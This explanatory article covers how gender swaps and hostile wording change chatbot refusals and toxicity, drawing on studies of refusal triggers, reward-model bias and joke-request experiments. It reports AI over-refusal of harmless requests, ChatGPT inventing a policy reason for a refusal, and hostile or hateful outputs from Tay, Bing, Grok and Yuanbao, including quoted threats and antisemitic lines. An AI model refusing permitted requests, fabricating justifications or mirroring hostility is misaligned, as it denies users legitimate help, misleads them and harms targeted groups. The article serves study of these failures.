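# How a prompt's wording changes bias and toxicity in chatbot answers: gendered jokes and mirrored hostility

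## What it means for an answer to depend on phrasing, and why it can

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are statistical models of text, and their answers depend on a request's wording as well as its substance. Changing the gender named in a request can change the answer. For example, a person types "tell me a joke about men" and gets a joke, then types "tell me a joke about women" and gets a polite refusal or a milder joke. Hostility can also change the answer. If a person asks why a spreadsheet formula fails, first politely and then with insults, the second answer may be curt, sarcastic or no different from the first.

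Researchers study the joke case with *matched prompts*, pairs of requests that differ in only one detail, such as "women" in place of "men". The *named gender* is the gender of the person or group the request is about. The *user's gender* is that of the person asking, who may state it or suggest it through a name or writing style. When a man asks for a joke about women, either gender could affect the answer. The simplest outcome to measure is the *refusal rate*, the share of requests of one kind that a model declines to fulfil. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) compares refusal rates for joke requests in which the teller and the target swap places. Because there can be tens of thousands of answers to label, researchers often use a *judge model*, a language model that labels or scores the outputs of other models.

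*Toxicity* covers rude, insulting, hateful or threatening language, but what counts as toxic depends on the definition or classifier. For online comments, *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition that depends on whether a comment is "likely to make you leave a discussion". A *toxicity score* is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be seen as toxic. It does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat. It can also miss harm. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) found low average scores for replies from a Chinese chatbot called Robert, even though the replies sometimes joked along with users who mentioned self-harm.

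*Mirrored toxicity* is toxicity in a model's output that rises with the toxicity of its input. A single rude reply to a rude message isn't evidence of mirroring unless a polite version of the same message gets a more polite reply.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

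P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability of every token in the answer depends on the prompt, so changing any word in the prompt can change all of those probabilities. Even a modest change at the first token can lead to a completely different answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the request about men the model gives "Why", a common first word of a joke, a probability of 0.70 and "Sorry" a probability of 0.02. After the request about women, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.20. Most users will get a joke in both cases, but one in five who ask about women will get an answer that starts with "Sorry", and the most likely words after that are those of a refusal.

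Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can also produce different answers. Researchers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token. A tiny shift in probabilities can then change the answer if two tokens are nearly tied, while even a large shift can leave it unchanged if one token is far ahead.

Swapping a gender word also rewords the prompt, so a changed answer after the swap is weaker evidence of gender bias than it seems. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions about imaginary patients. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, a difference too small to tell from chance. When they applied the same comparison to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests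 still showed an effect beyond that of paraphrase. However, on a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies, they found a small but clear gender bias in a consistent direction. To count as an effect of gender, a change has to be larger than the effect of harmless rewording or push answers steadily one way.

How a model handles a prompt also depends on how far its developers have trained it. A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. It normally produces a *continuation*, text that carries on a passage, rather than a reply to a user. Given half a news story, it writes more of the story. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, because both follow questions on the web.

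*Assistant training* comes next. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, and harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Usually they then have people or another AI choose the better of two answers to the same request. They use these preferences to build a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and train the language model to produce answers that score high. The model still writes one token at a time, but with changed probabilities, and patterns from the first stage of training can remain.

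An answer also depends on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. Every token the model generates depends on these instructions, so the same model can reply differently to the same insult if it is told to "be brief and formal" rather than "match the user's energy". Each token also depends on earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own replies.

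### Four candidate causes

Conditional generation explains why phrasing can matter, but not why insults in a prompt should lead to insults in the answer, or why "women" should lead to more refusals than "men". There are four proposed explanations, which can all be true at once but lead to different predictions.

The oldest explanation is that hostile text follows hostile text in the training data. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had paid workers label 2,000 threads from the discussion site Reddit, along with replies to them written by two early models, DialoGPT and GPT-3. Human replies agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones. The models' replies also agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, so the replies come mostly from people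 who approve. If so, a model trained on replies learns nothing from the people who disapproved silently.

The labels are rough, because the workers often disagreed about what counted as agreement, but an automated count over 5 million threads showed the same tendency. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, and its offensive replies contained little profanity (3%, against 40% for GPT-3). The lean towards agreement remained, which suggests that filtering the data is not enough to fix it. These models date from 2019 and 2020, before assistant training became standard, and this explanation predicts that the effect is strongest without such training, in base models, and in continuations. It also predicts that hostile text anywhere in the prompt will produce the effect, even a quoted passage that insults nobody present.

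A second explanation comes from linguistics. In 2021 Jonathan Culpeper and Vittorio Tantucci proposed the principle of (im)politeness reciprocity, which *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* applies to chatbots. According to the principle, people in conversation feel "pressure to match the perceived or anticipated (im)politeness" of the other side. The two linguists compare this to keeping accounts, where a polite request creates a credit and an insult creates a debit, and the other person balances the account by complying politely or insulting back. The pressure is mainly moral, and people can resist it. Pointedly declining to return an insult counts as taking the high ground only because a return was expected. Power matters too, since a boss has more freedom than an employee not to return politeness.

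A language model has no motive of its own to return rudeness or courtesy, so it could have learned reciprocity only from human text. To that extent, the linguistic explanation is a special case of the training-data one, but it leads to more specific predictions. Rudeness aimed at the chatbot should affect its answer more than rudeness in a quoted passage, and polite messages should get polite replies. The matching should also build up over successive turns, which is why *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* used whole quarrels over parking spaces instead of single insults.

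Chatbots do not automatically match a user's hostility. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a field trial, researchers had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments online. About 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility from the human side, and the chatbots typically stayed calm, though this may be because they had been instructed to encourage reflection.

The third explanation concerns refusals rather than insults. When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, it can learn to associate refusal with harmless features of those requests, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls refusal triggers. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video involves fraud, but it also includes the words "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Xue and colleagues used a language model to remove the harm from harmful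 training requests, then tried the resulting harmless requests on a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed. It refused 4% of them. After training on refusals alone, it refused 100%. Even when ordinary questions and answers carried four-fifths of the weight in training, it refused 71%, and 45% of versions reworded to resemble the originals less.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced the effect to single words. They trained base models from 2024 on a small set of ordinary and harmful requests. In one experiment, the training answer to a harmful request began with a stock refusal sentence only if the request contained a chosen word; answers to the other harmful requests explained the harm without that sentence. When the chosen word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered, such as how to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to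 72%. When another word was chosen, the share stayed between 88% and 90%. For harmless "money" questions, the share fell from 60% to 42% when any other word was chosen, and to 36% when "money" was. So the drop is partly specific to the chosen word and partly spreads to questions that don't contain it.

Names of social groups, like the word "shoot", can lead a model to refuse harmless prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 openly downloadable models. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, refused about 9% of harmless prompts overall, but 16% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. A slightly older model in the same family refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory. Refusal patterns were similar within a developer's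 family of models and differed between families, which points to training choices more than to model size.

None of these three studies compared "men" with "women" directly, so applying their findings to the joke request is an inference. If the refused training examples include many demeaning requests about women and few about men, the word "women" will raise the refusal rate by itself. In that case, base models should show no gap between the two words, the user's tone should make little difference, and harmless requests about women should be refused more often along with nasty ones.

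The last candidate explanation is that developers reward or instruct a model to match the user. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, showed in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* how a reward can do this without anybody intending it. They took answers with no gendered words and scored each one twice with a widely available reward model, once as a reply to a prompt about a man and once as a reply to the same prompt about a woman. The same answer scored higher under the prompt about a man in 74% of comparisons, by 0.24 points on average.

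That average matters less than a second component of the gap. The usual training method compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so a flat bonus for male prompts cancels out, but the second component does not. Answers the model had written for the male prompt gained 0.38 points under that prompt, while answers written for the female prompt gained only 0.09 under it. Half the gap, about 0.15, is a bonus for fitting an answer to the gender in its own prompt, and training pushes the model toward answers that earn this bonus. Demir and colleagues began with a model whose example answers never mentioned people and which treated the genders nearly alike. Ordinary reward training made the model more helpful but also widened the differences between groups.

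The evidence is thinner for tone than for gender. Demir and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models favoured answers that matched a user's stated views, which could teach a model to agree with a hateful remark. Written instructions may well have the opposite effect. In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI writes that the assistant "should recognize the user's situation and emotional state". A model that followed this would give an angry user a gentler answer. If developers' choices are the main cause, tone matching should differ between companies, and it should change when a company updates its model or when a line is added to the system prompt.

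### When a difference is unfair

The standard yardstick for matched prompts is counterfactual fairness: changing only a protected attribute, such as gender, should not change the output. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced it for decisions about individuals, such as loans and insurance. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other facts on record and Ŷ for the prediction. The prediction is fair if, for a person with X = x and A = a, and for every possible outcome y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

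P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides concern the same person. The right-hand side describes what the prediction would have been if that person had belonged to the other group and everything that follows from membership had changed too.

An example from Kusner and colleagues shows why that last condition matters. They imagine an insurer who ignores race but sets prices by the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Drivers of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them. Deleting "I am a woman" from a prompt has the same weakness if the user's name or style of writing still reveals her gender.

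Garg and colleagues applied the idea to text by replacing one group's name with another's and requiring the two scores to differ by no more than a small margin. In their example, a toxicity classifier fails this test badly, rating "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. This result is also a reason for caution when using such classifiers to measure toxicity. Free-form answers are harder to compare because two good answers rarely share their wording, so Demir and colleagues ask whether the advice, the assumptions about the person, the supporting information and the tone stay the same.

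Some answers should change with the group named in the question. A question about pelvic pain calls for different possible diagnoses in a man and a woman, and a request for notable female film-makers needs different names from a request for male ones. Demir and colleagues reviewed 2,582 matched pairs of prompts that differed by race or gender. They judged that 1,737 pairs called for equivalent answers and 379 for different ones, while either approach was acceptable for the other 466. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) add legal cases, such as the American military draft, which applies only to men. They reviewed 37 tests of bias in language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model could pass such tests by ignoring groups. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models do something close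 to that, using equal treatment as a shortcut even where they can identify the relevant difference. Asking ten models to name the difference before deciding improved their results on four benchmarks.

Jokes are a harder case than diagnoses because whether a model should treat jokes about women and jokes about men alike is, in the distinction Wang and colleagues draw, a question of value and not of fact. On one view the two requests are equivalent, and a model that grants one and refuses the other discriminates. On another view, a joke that demeans women adds to a longer history of harm, and Garg and colleagues warn that forcing equal treatment on such pairs can hurt the more vulnerable group. The second view has some force when the request is for a cruel joke, but much less when it is only "tell me a joke about women", which asks for nothing demeaning. If a model refuses that request more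 often than the same request about men, the difference looks like the word-level caution that Kim and Kim produced in their experiments.

### Starting an offence, agreeing with one, and posing as an expert

No test for hostility is as simple as the word swap, because a user's anger is often relevant to a good answer. It helps instead to distinguish the ways a conversation can go wrong. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) names three.

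In the instigator effect, the system produces harmful content itself. Dinan and colleagues also call this the Tay effect, after a chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and soon shut down because of its offensive posts. In the yea-sayer effect, or ELIZA effect, the user says something offensive and the system goes along with it. The second name comes from an early chatbot that turned users' own phrases back on them. Dinan and colleagues give the example of Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot, which answered "Heck women:(" when told that women exaggerate their problems at work. In the impostor effect, the system gives unsafe advice as if it were an expert. A person taking a strong opioid painkiller asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks were safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that drinking until ten was fine.

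Only the yea-sayer effect is mirroring. When a model insults a courteous user, its toxicity has not risen with the user's, and the Siri exchange contains no hostility on either side. Dinan and colleagues define the yea-sayer effect broadly, as an inappropriate response to harmful content, so it includes a chatbot that returns an insult as well as one that agrees with a slur.

When a chatbot agrees with an offensive remark, the failure is easy to miss. A toxicity classifier that scores "I agree with you!" alone will give it a low score, whatever the user had just said. This failure is also harder to train away than offensive language the chatbot produces itself. Dinan and colleagues point to an experiment in which a chatbot trained on filtered data produced less offensive language of its own but still responded badly to abuse. Cleaner data can remove offensive phrases from a model's output,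 but declining to agree with an offensive remark depends on recognising that the remark is offensive.

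## Reported cases: refused jokes and chatbots that turned hostile

Complaints about unequal jokes began within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Awesome Capital's *Woke ChatGPT's 'built-in ideological bias' could do more harm than good* (2023), a blog's copy of a January 2023 press article, reports that users easily got a joke about men, but that the chatbot called jokes about women "derogatory or demeaning" and also refused to joke about overweight people.

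A report like this can establish that something happened but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the users who got an ordinary answer and posted nothing. It rarely explains the cause either, since the same answer could result from the training data, assistant training, a system prompt or chance.

### Jokes about men, women, Jews and Muslims

The best source for ChatGPT's exact answers is *ChatGPT tells jokes about Jews, won't produce jokes about Muslims*, a 2023 article in The College Fix, a conservative American news site about universities. When the site requested a joke about men, ChatGPT asked why the man put his money in the freezer and answered, "Because he wanted cold hard cash!" When the site requested one about women, ChatGPT declined, writing that it was "important to be mindful of promoting inclusive and respectful language" and that it tried to avoid stereotypes.

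The pun about cold cash works just as well with a woman at the freezer, so the chatbot could have answered the second request with a harmless joke too. That makes the refusal hard to defend as caution about demeaning content. It looks more like the word-level caution in Kim and Kim's experiments, though the article gives only one answer to each request.

The same article describes a longer test by Jerry Coyne, an emeritus professor of ecology at the University of Chicago. ChatGPT gave Coyne jokes about Jews, Christians, Hindus and atheists, but refused to joke about Muslims out of "respect to all cultures and religions". Coyne reworded the request several times and got much the same answer. ChatGPT also refused jokes about Mormons, so it is hard to find a consistent rule for which religions it protects. Coyne pointed out that jokes about Muslims exist online, so a lack of examples couldn't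 explain the refusal, and guessed that the chatbot had learned to treat all such jokes as potentially offensive. Coyne also thought that data rather than people had programmed the chatbot, but that explanation leaves out assistant training.

Ynetnews' *ChatGPT avoids Muslim jokes, but antisemitic ones are fine* compared two versions of ChatGPT. The paid version, which ran on the newer GPT-4, refused jokes about Muslims but told jokes about Jews, including one that relied on the stereotype of Jewish stinginess. The free version, which ran on GPT-3.5, treated the two groups alike by refusing both kinds of joke. Itamar Golan, who runs a company that sells security software for AI, suggested to Ynetnews that the training data more often presents Muslims as a minority to be treated with care. He added that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less cautious after users complained about GPT-3.5. That change would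 explain the difference between versions if it made GPT-4 less cautious about some groups and not others, but Golan offered no test of either explanation. Neither Ynetnews nor the College Fix printed a reply from OpenAI.

According to an undated report by Israel National News, an Israeli user found that ChatGPT joked about Jews but refused to joke about Muslims. Some commenters wrote that ChatGPT had refused to joke about any religious group, while others also got inconsistent treatment. Anthropic's Claude behaved like ChatGPT at first, but refused a further joke about Jews after the user confronted it. Google's Gemini refused to joke about Jews or a Palestinian but told two jokes about Israelis. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, joked about every religion, while Microsoft's Copilot didn't joke about any.

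### The arithmetic of a single screenshot

Some of this variation is what chance alone would produce. Suppose a chatbot refuses a joke about men with probability *p* and a joke about women with probability *q*, and a user tries each request once in a fresh conversation. Then

P(men told, women refused) = (1 − *p*) × *q*

If the chatbot treats the two requests alike and refuses each half the time, the chance that it refuses a given one and answers the other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One user in four will therefore see what looks like bias, even though the chatbot has none. If ten people try it, the chance that at least one of them gets that result is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Even a chatbot that refuses only 5% of both requests will produce the pattern for about 48 users in every thousand, which is more than enough for a viral post.

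If a heavily biased chatbot refuses 10% of requests for jokes about men and 90% of requests for jokes about women, the probability that it tells a joke about men and refuses one about women is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For the even-handed chatbot, the probability is 0.25. A person who tries each request once and gets this result therefore has only weak evidence of bias, favouring the biased chatbot by about three to one.

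A screenshot seen online is even weaker evidence. When thousands of people try both jokes, someone will see the chatbot refuse the one about women and tell the one about men, whether or not it is biased, and post the result. The opposite screenshots would be more informative. An even-handed chatbot should refuse the joke about men and tell the one about women just as often, so a lack of such screenshots would suggest a real bias if people were equally keen to post both kinds. They probably weren't in 2023, when "woke" chatbots were a popular complaint.

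Coyne's test is stronger than the College Fix's because it used repeated requests. A chatbot that refuses half the time will refuse five requests in a row only about 3% of the time, if each request is made in a new conversation. If Coyne made them all in one chat, the first refusal could have influenced the rest, and five refusals may be little more evidence than one. A fair estimate of the gap in refusal rates needs many separate trials of both requests, as in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

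### "Sexy men" and "sexy women"

The clearest case of a company admitting to unequal treatment involves pictures. On 25 March 2025 OpenAI launched a new image generator inside ChatGPT. NDTV's *User claims ChatGPT blocks sexy women query, allows sexy men* (2025) reports that a user on X posted screenshots in which it drew a "sexy man" but refused to "draw a sexy woman", on the grounds that the picture "goes against our policy". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day: "That's a bug, should be allowed, will fix."

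The user had also pressed ChatGPT for a reason, and Awesome Capital's *ChatGPT won't generate images of 'sexy women'* (2025), a copy of a New York Post article, quotes the answer. ChatGPT wrote that people usually take "sexy" to mean confidence, physique or fashion for men, while for women the word can more easily be "overly sexual or objectifying, which is where the content policy draws the line". Altman's reply contradicts this. If the picture should have been allowed, ChatGPT had produced a plausible justification for a rule that didn't exist. A chatbot's explanation of a refusal is also generated text, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

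Altman's reply establishes that OpenAI didn't intend the difference, but not whether the fault lay in the model's training, its instructions or a separate filter, or how many users the fault affected.

### Tay and Bing

The most important detail about a hostile chatbot answer is what the user wrote before it. News reports often leave this out, and the first famous case shows how much it matters.

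Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down within a day. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) describes Tay as an experiment by the company's research arm and its Bing search unit. Its designers gave it the manner of a young American woman. Outside the Beltway, an American politics blog, quotes an article that lists "Hitler was right, I hate the Jews" among the statements trolls got Tay to make. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised on 25 March for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets".

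Some of those tweets only repeated what users had told Tay to say, Neowin explains, and people then shared them widely without context. A tweet repeated on command shows that Tay lacked a filter, but not how it responded to hostility. However, eWeek describes Tay as first parroting hateful remarks and later generating its own. Readers can't tell the two kinds of tweet apart without the preceding messages. Tay also predates today's large language models, so its behavior isn't evidence about theirs.

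In February 2023, Microsoft opened Bing's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's language-model technology, to a limited group of users. In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, the chatbot complained about past news coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and threatened to expose the reporter. It grew more hostile when the reporter asked it to explain itself. The chatbot wrote "you are one of the most evil and worst people in history", according to the AP story published by NBC DFW as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. It also called the reporter short and ugly, with bad teeth, and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a 1990s murder.

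After the first week of testing, Microsoft gave two explanations in its blog post *The new Bing & Edge*. Sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes tried to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked", which could lead to a style the company hadn't intended. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users wouldn't run into it.

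The developer's description of mirrored tone in its own product fits the Associated Press conversation badly. The agency found that Bing turned defensive after a handful of questions, and by its account the reporter pushed back and asked about errors but didn't throw insults. The reporter's scepticism may well have started the quarrel, since arguments in human text often start that way. Bing's own replies then became part of the conversation, and each hostile one made another more likely. In that case, much of the escalation would have come from Bing matching the tone of its own earlier replies.

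Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, called it "disingenuous" of Microsoft to treat the failures as a matter of tone, because its chatbot also defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. He thought Microsoft had removed the protections that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. The Associated Press noted that ChatGPT was far less likely to produce insults and usually declined to engage with provocation. Both chatbots used OpenAI's technology, so the difference suggests that tone matching depends on later training and instructions as well as the original text data.

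Microsoft responded by capping conversations at five exchanges per session and 50 exchanges per day. In its follow-up post announcing the cap, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Short sessions leave less room for hostility to build up in either the user's messages or the model's, so even if the cap worked, it wouldn't show which mattered more.

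### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers questions publicly on X, where anyone can tag it in a thread. On 8 July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic messages. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces their start to a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed by a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok attacked the post and said of the surname, "Every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. Users asked what it meant. In one reply, which CBS News quotes, Grok called the remark "a cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme" and wrote that people with such surnames kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism.

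The posts attracted far-right users. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) places the most notorious exchange in the comments under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab. A user asked Grok which person from 20th-century history was "best suited to deal with this problem". Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question". When another user asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

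The question about a historical figure contains no insult, but its meaning depends on the rest of the thread, where "this problem" meant Jewish people and Grok had written some of the hateful material itself. If a classifier scored only the user's last message, Grok's praise for Hitler would appear to follow a harmless question, and the score would not reflect the hostility that led to it.

Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That Friday xAI gave a fuller account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update had accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a system at a time to find which part causes a behaviour, and blamed three instructions: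 to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging; and to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and "reflect that in your response".

Software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog. According to the statement, the instruction about tone made Grok prioritise earlier posts in the thread, "including any unsavory posts", over answering responsibly or refusing. The three lines together reinforced any leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech. xAI apologised, removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

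The xAI case gives the most direct support to the idea that chatbots mirror hostility because a developer tells them to match the user. xAI experimented on its own system, whereas Microsoft only said what it believed about Bing. But xAI published its conclusions without the test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the line about tone contributed compared with the other two. Willison also found that the line about offending the politically correct appears nowhere in the history of the system prompts xAI had published, so people who had read those prompts would not have known about it.

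Many early reports pointed to another possible cause, a change in Grok's published instructions. Just before the incident, xAI had told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, provided, as Fortune (2025) noted, that they were substantiated. This change concerned what Grok could claim rather than its tone. Unlike mirroring, it might explain the posts that, according to Engadget, contained Nazi references without any prompting from users.

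An incident two months earlier shows that an instruction can be enough, even without a hostile thread. In May 2025, Grok answered a question about a baseball pitcher's pay by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa. Czopek reports that xAI said somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation.

### Cases from 2026

Grok was in the news again in March 2026, after users began asking it for "vulgar" posts about football clubs. JOE's *Liverpool launch complaint over despicable post made by X AI bot Grok* (2026) quotes one request, which named Liverpool's fans and told Grok not to forget "Hillsborough and heysel", two stadium disasters, and not to "hold back". Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that Grok's post falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died, and insulted the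 city. After a similar request from a Celtic-branded account, Grok blamed Rangers for a 1971 disaster at Rangers' own ground.

These users asked for abuse outright, so the posts show Grok following instructions more than mirroring hostility. A polite request for a vulgar post might have worked as well. Liverpool and Manchester United complained, and the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". X opened an investigation, according to *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts' regarding Hillsborough* (Vurley, 2026). LBC reported that many of the posts were gone but that nobody had announced a change to Grok's protections. Grok was not answering some requests for vulgar posts, which Sky Sports took as a possible sign that it now blocked certain terms.

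A milder case from August 2026 comes closer to mirroring. Graham Barlow, a journalist, had used phrases like "God damn" while chatting with ChatGPT about a television series, and ChatGPT then used a much stronger swear word to condemn a character's actions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* adds that Barlow's colleagues and users in two Reddit threads had also noticed more swearing. Barlow's mild language may have prompted the stronger word, but so many people noticing the swearing within days is at least as strong a sign that the product had changed. The swearing was also aimed at a fictional villain, not at anyone in the conversation.

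Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, turned hostile in two incidents where the user had not been hostile. In the first, at the start of January, a user was asking it to debug and modify website code. Yuanbao answered, "Why are you so annoying?" and finished with "Get lost now!", in EyeShenzhen's (2026) translation. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that the user posted screenshots and a screen recording, and said there had been two such outbursts within two hours. Tencent apologised for "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output".

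In February, a man in Xi'an used Yuanbao to make a greeting image for Chinese New Year's Eve. After several rounds of changes, Yuanbao replaced the festive message with an obscenity about his mother. Tencent blamed abnormal outputs in conversations with several turns, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). Both users had been asking for revisions, and in human text, people often become irritated after many revisions. The insults might have come from that pattern, but Tencent has published nothing that would test this.

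In the January case, Tencent checked its log and confirmed that the user had done nothing to trigger the insult. Few other reports of hostile chatbots include such a check. Yuanbao's insult was therefore not mirrored toxicity. The case also makes any screenshot of a rude reply to a rude message weaker evidence that the message caused the reply, because a chatbot that sometimes insults polite users will sometimes insult rude ones by coincidence.

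## Experiments that swap the gender in a request for a joke

Most complaints about unequal jokes were based on a handful of requests. In a study released in April 2026, Kim and colleagues sent 61,600 joke requests to five models and varied who was telling the joke, which most of the complaints had left out. In four of the five models, requests for a man's joke about a woman failed 21 to 39 percentage points more often than requests for a woman's joke about a man.

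### Eighty requests and 33 identities

The study uses 80 request templates with blanks for the identities of the speaker, who tells the joke, and the target, whom the joke is about. Forty templates are openly benign, such as a request for a lighthearted joke about the target's hairstyle. The other forty are openly malicious, such as a request for a joke that mocks the target's appearance or attacks the target for being lazy. Thirty of the 80 templates set a scene, such as a TikTok skit, a group chat or a satirical speech.

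The 33 identities fall into ten categories, including race, religion, wealth, body type and profession. The speaker and the target always come from the same category and can share an identity, so a janitor can joke about a lawyer or another janitor but not about a Hindu. This gives 121 combinations and, with 80 templates, 9,680 requests per model, or 48,400 for all five models. A second version of each template leaves out the speaker, which gives another 13,200 requests across the five models. These requests come closest to "tell me a joke about women".

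Some templates begin "I am a", which states the user's identity. Others tell the model "You are a", and many ask for a joke "from a" person of some kind. Kim and colleagues pool all of these, so their results can't isolate the effect of the user's gender.

The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4, all from 2024 or 2025. Kim and colleagues included Grok because they regarded it as trained with less censorship. A bias that also appeared in Grok would more likely come from the training data than from safety training. Each model answered each request once, with ordinary random sampling and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

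GPT-4o then judged whether each answer fulfilled its request. It ignored disclaimers, so an answer that scolded the user and then told the joke counted as fulfilling the request. An answer with a different joke from the one requested counted as a refusal. In one example of a refusal from GPT-4o's instructions, a man asks for a joke about women being bad at driving and gets one about a man who won't take directions from a GPS with a female voice.

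This broad definition matters because the models refused in different ways. About 87% of Claude's refusals were flat. DeepSeek mostly suggested another kind of humour, while GPT-4o gave a flat refusal in 42% of cases and wrote a substitute joke in 35%. GPT-4o's way of refusing also varied with the identities involved. When it turned down a white person's joke about a black person, 63% of its refusals were flat. When the identities were swapped, only 25% were flat, and nearly half came with a substitute joke.

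### Two measures of a gap

Write RR(A→B) for the refusal rate when a speaker of identity A jokes about a target of identity B. The *asymmetric refusal rate* is the difference between the two directions:

ARR(A, B) = |RR(A→B) − RR(B→A)|

Averaged over all the models except Grok, the refusal rate was 47% for a lawyer's jokes about a janitor and 20% for a janitor's jokes about a lawyer. The asymmetric refusal rate is therefore |47 − 20| = 27 percentage points. Because this is an absolute value, it doesn't show which direction was refused more often.

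The *speaker effect* compares a request that names a speaker with the same request without one:

SE(A→B) = RR(A→B) − RR(B)

Kim and colleagues measured a speaker effect of −16.25 percentage points for DeepSeek when requests for a joke about a man named a woman as the speaker. The negative value means that DeepSeek refused these requests less often than those that named no speaker. To illustrate with invented counts, if DeepSeek refused 40 of the 80 requests that named no speaker and 27 of the 80 that named a woman, the effect would be 33.75% − 50% = −16.25 points.

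### The gap between women and men

The second column of the table gives the asymmetric refusal rate for women and men. Every model refused a man's jokes about a woman more often than a woman's jokes about a man. The third column gives the speaker effect for a woman joking about a man, and the last column gives an estimate explained below. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Gap when speaker and target swap | Effect of naming a woman as speaker of a joke about a man | Estimated gap with no speaker |
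|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.5 | −6.3 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | −1.3 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 38.8 | −16.3 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 21.3 | −5.0 | 16 |
| Grok 4 | 6.3 | −5.0 | 1 |

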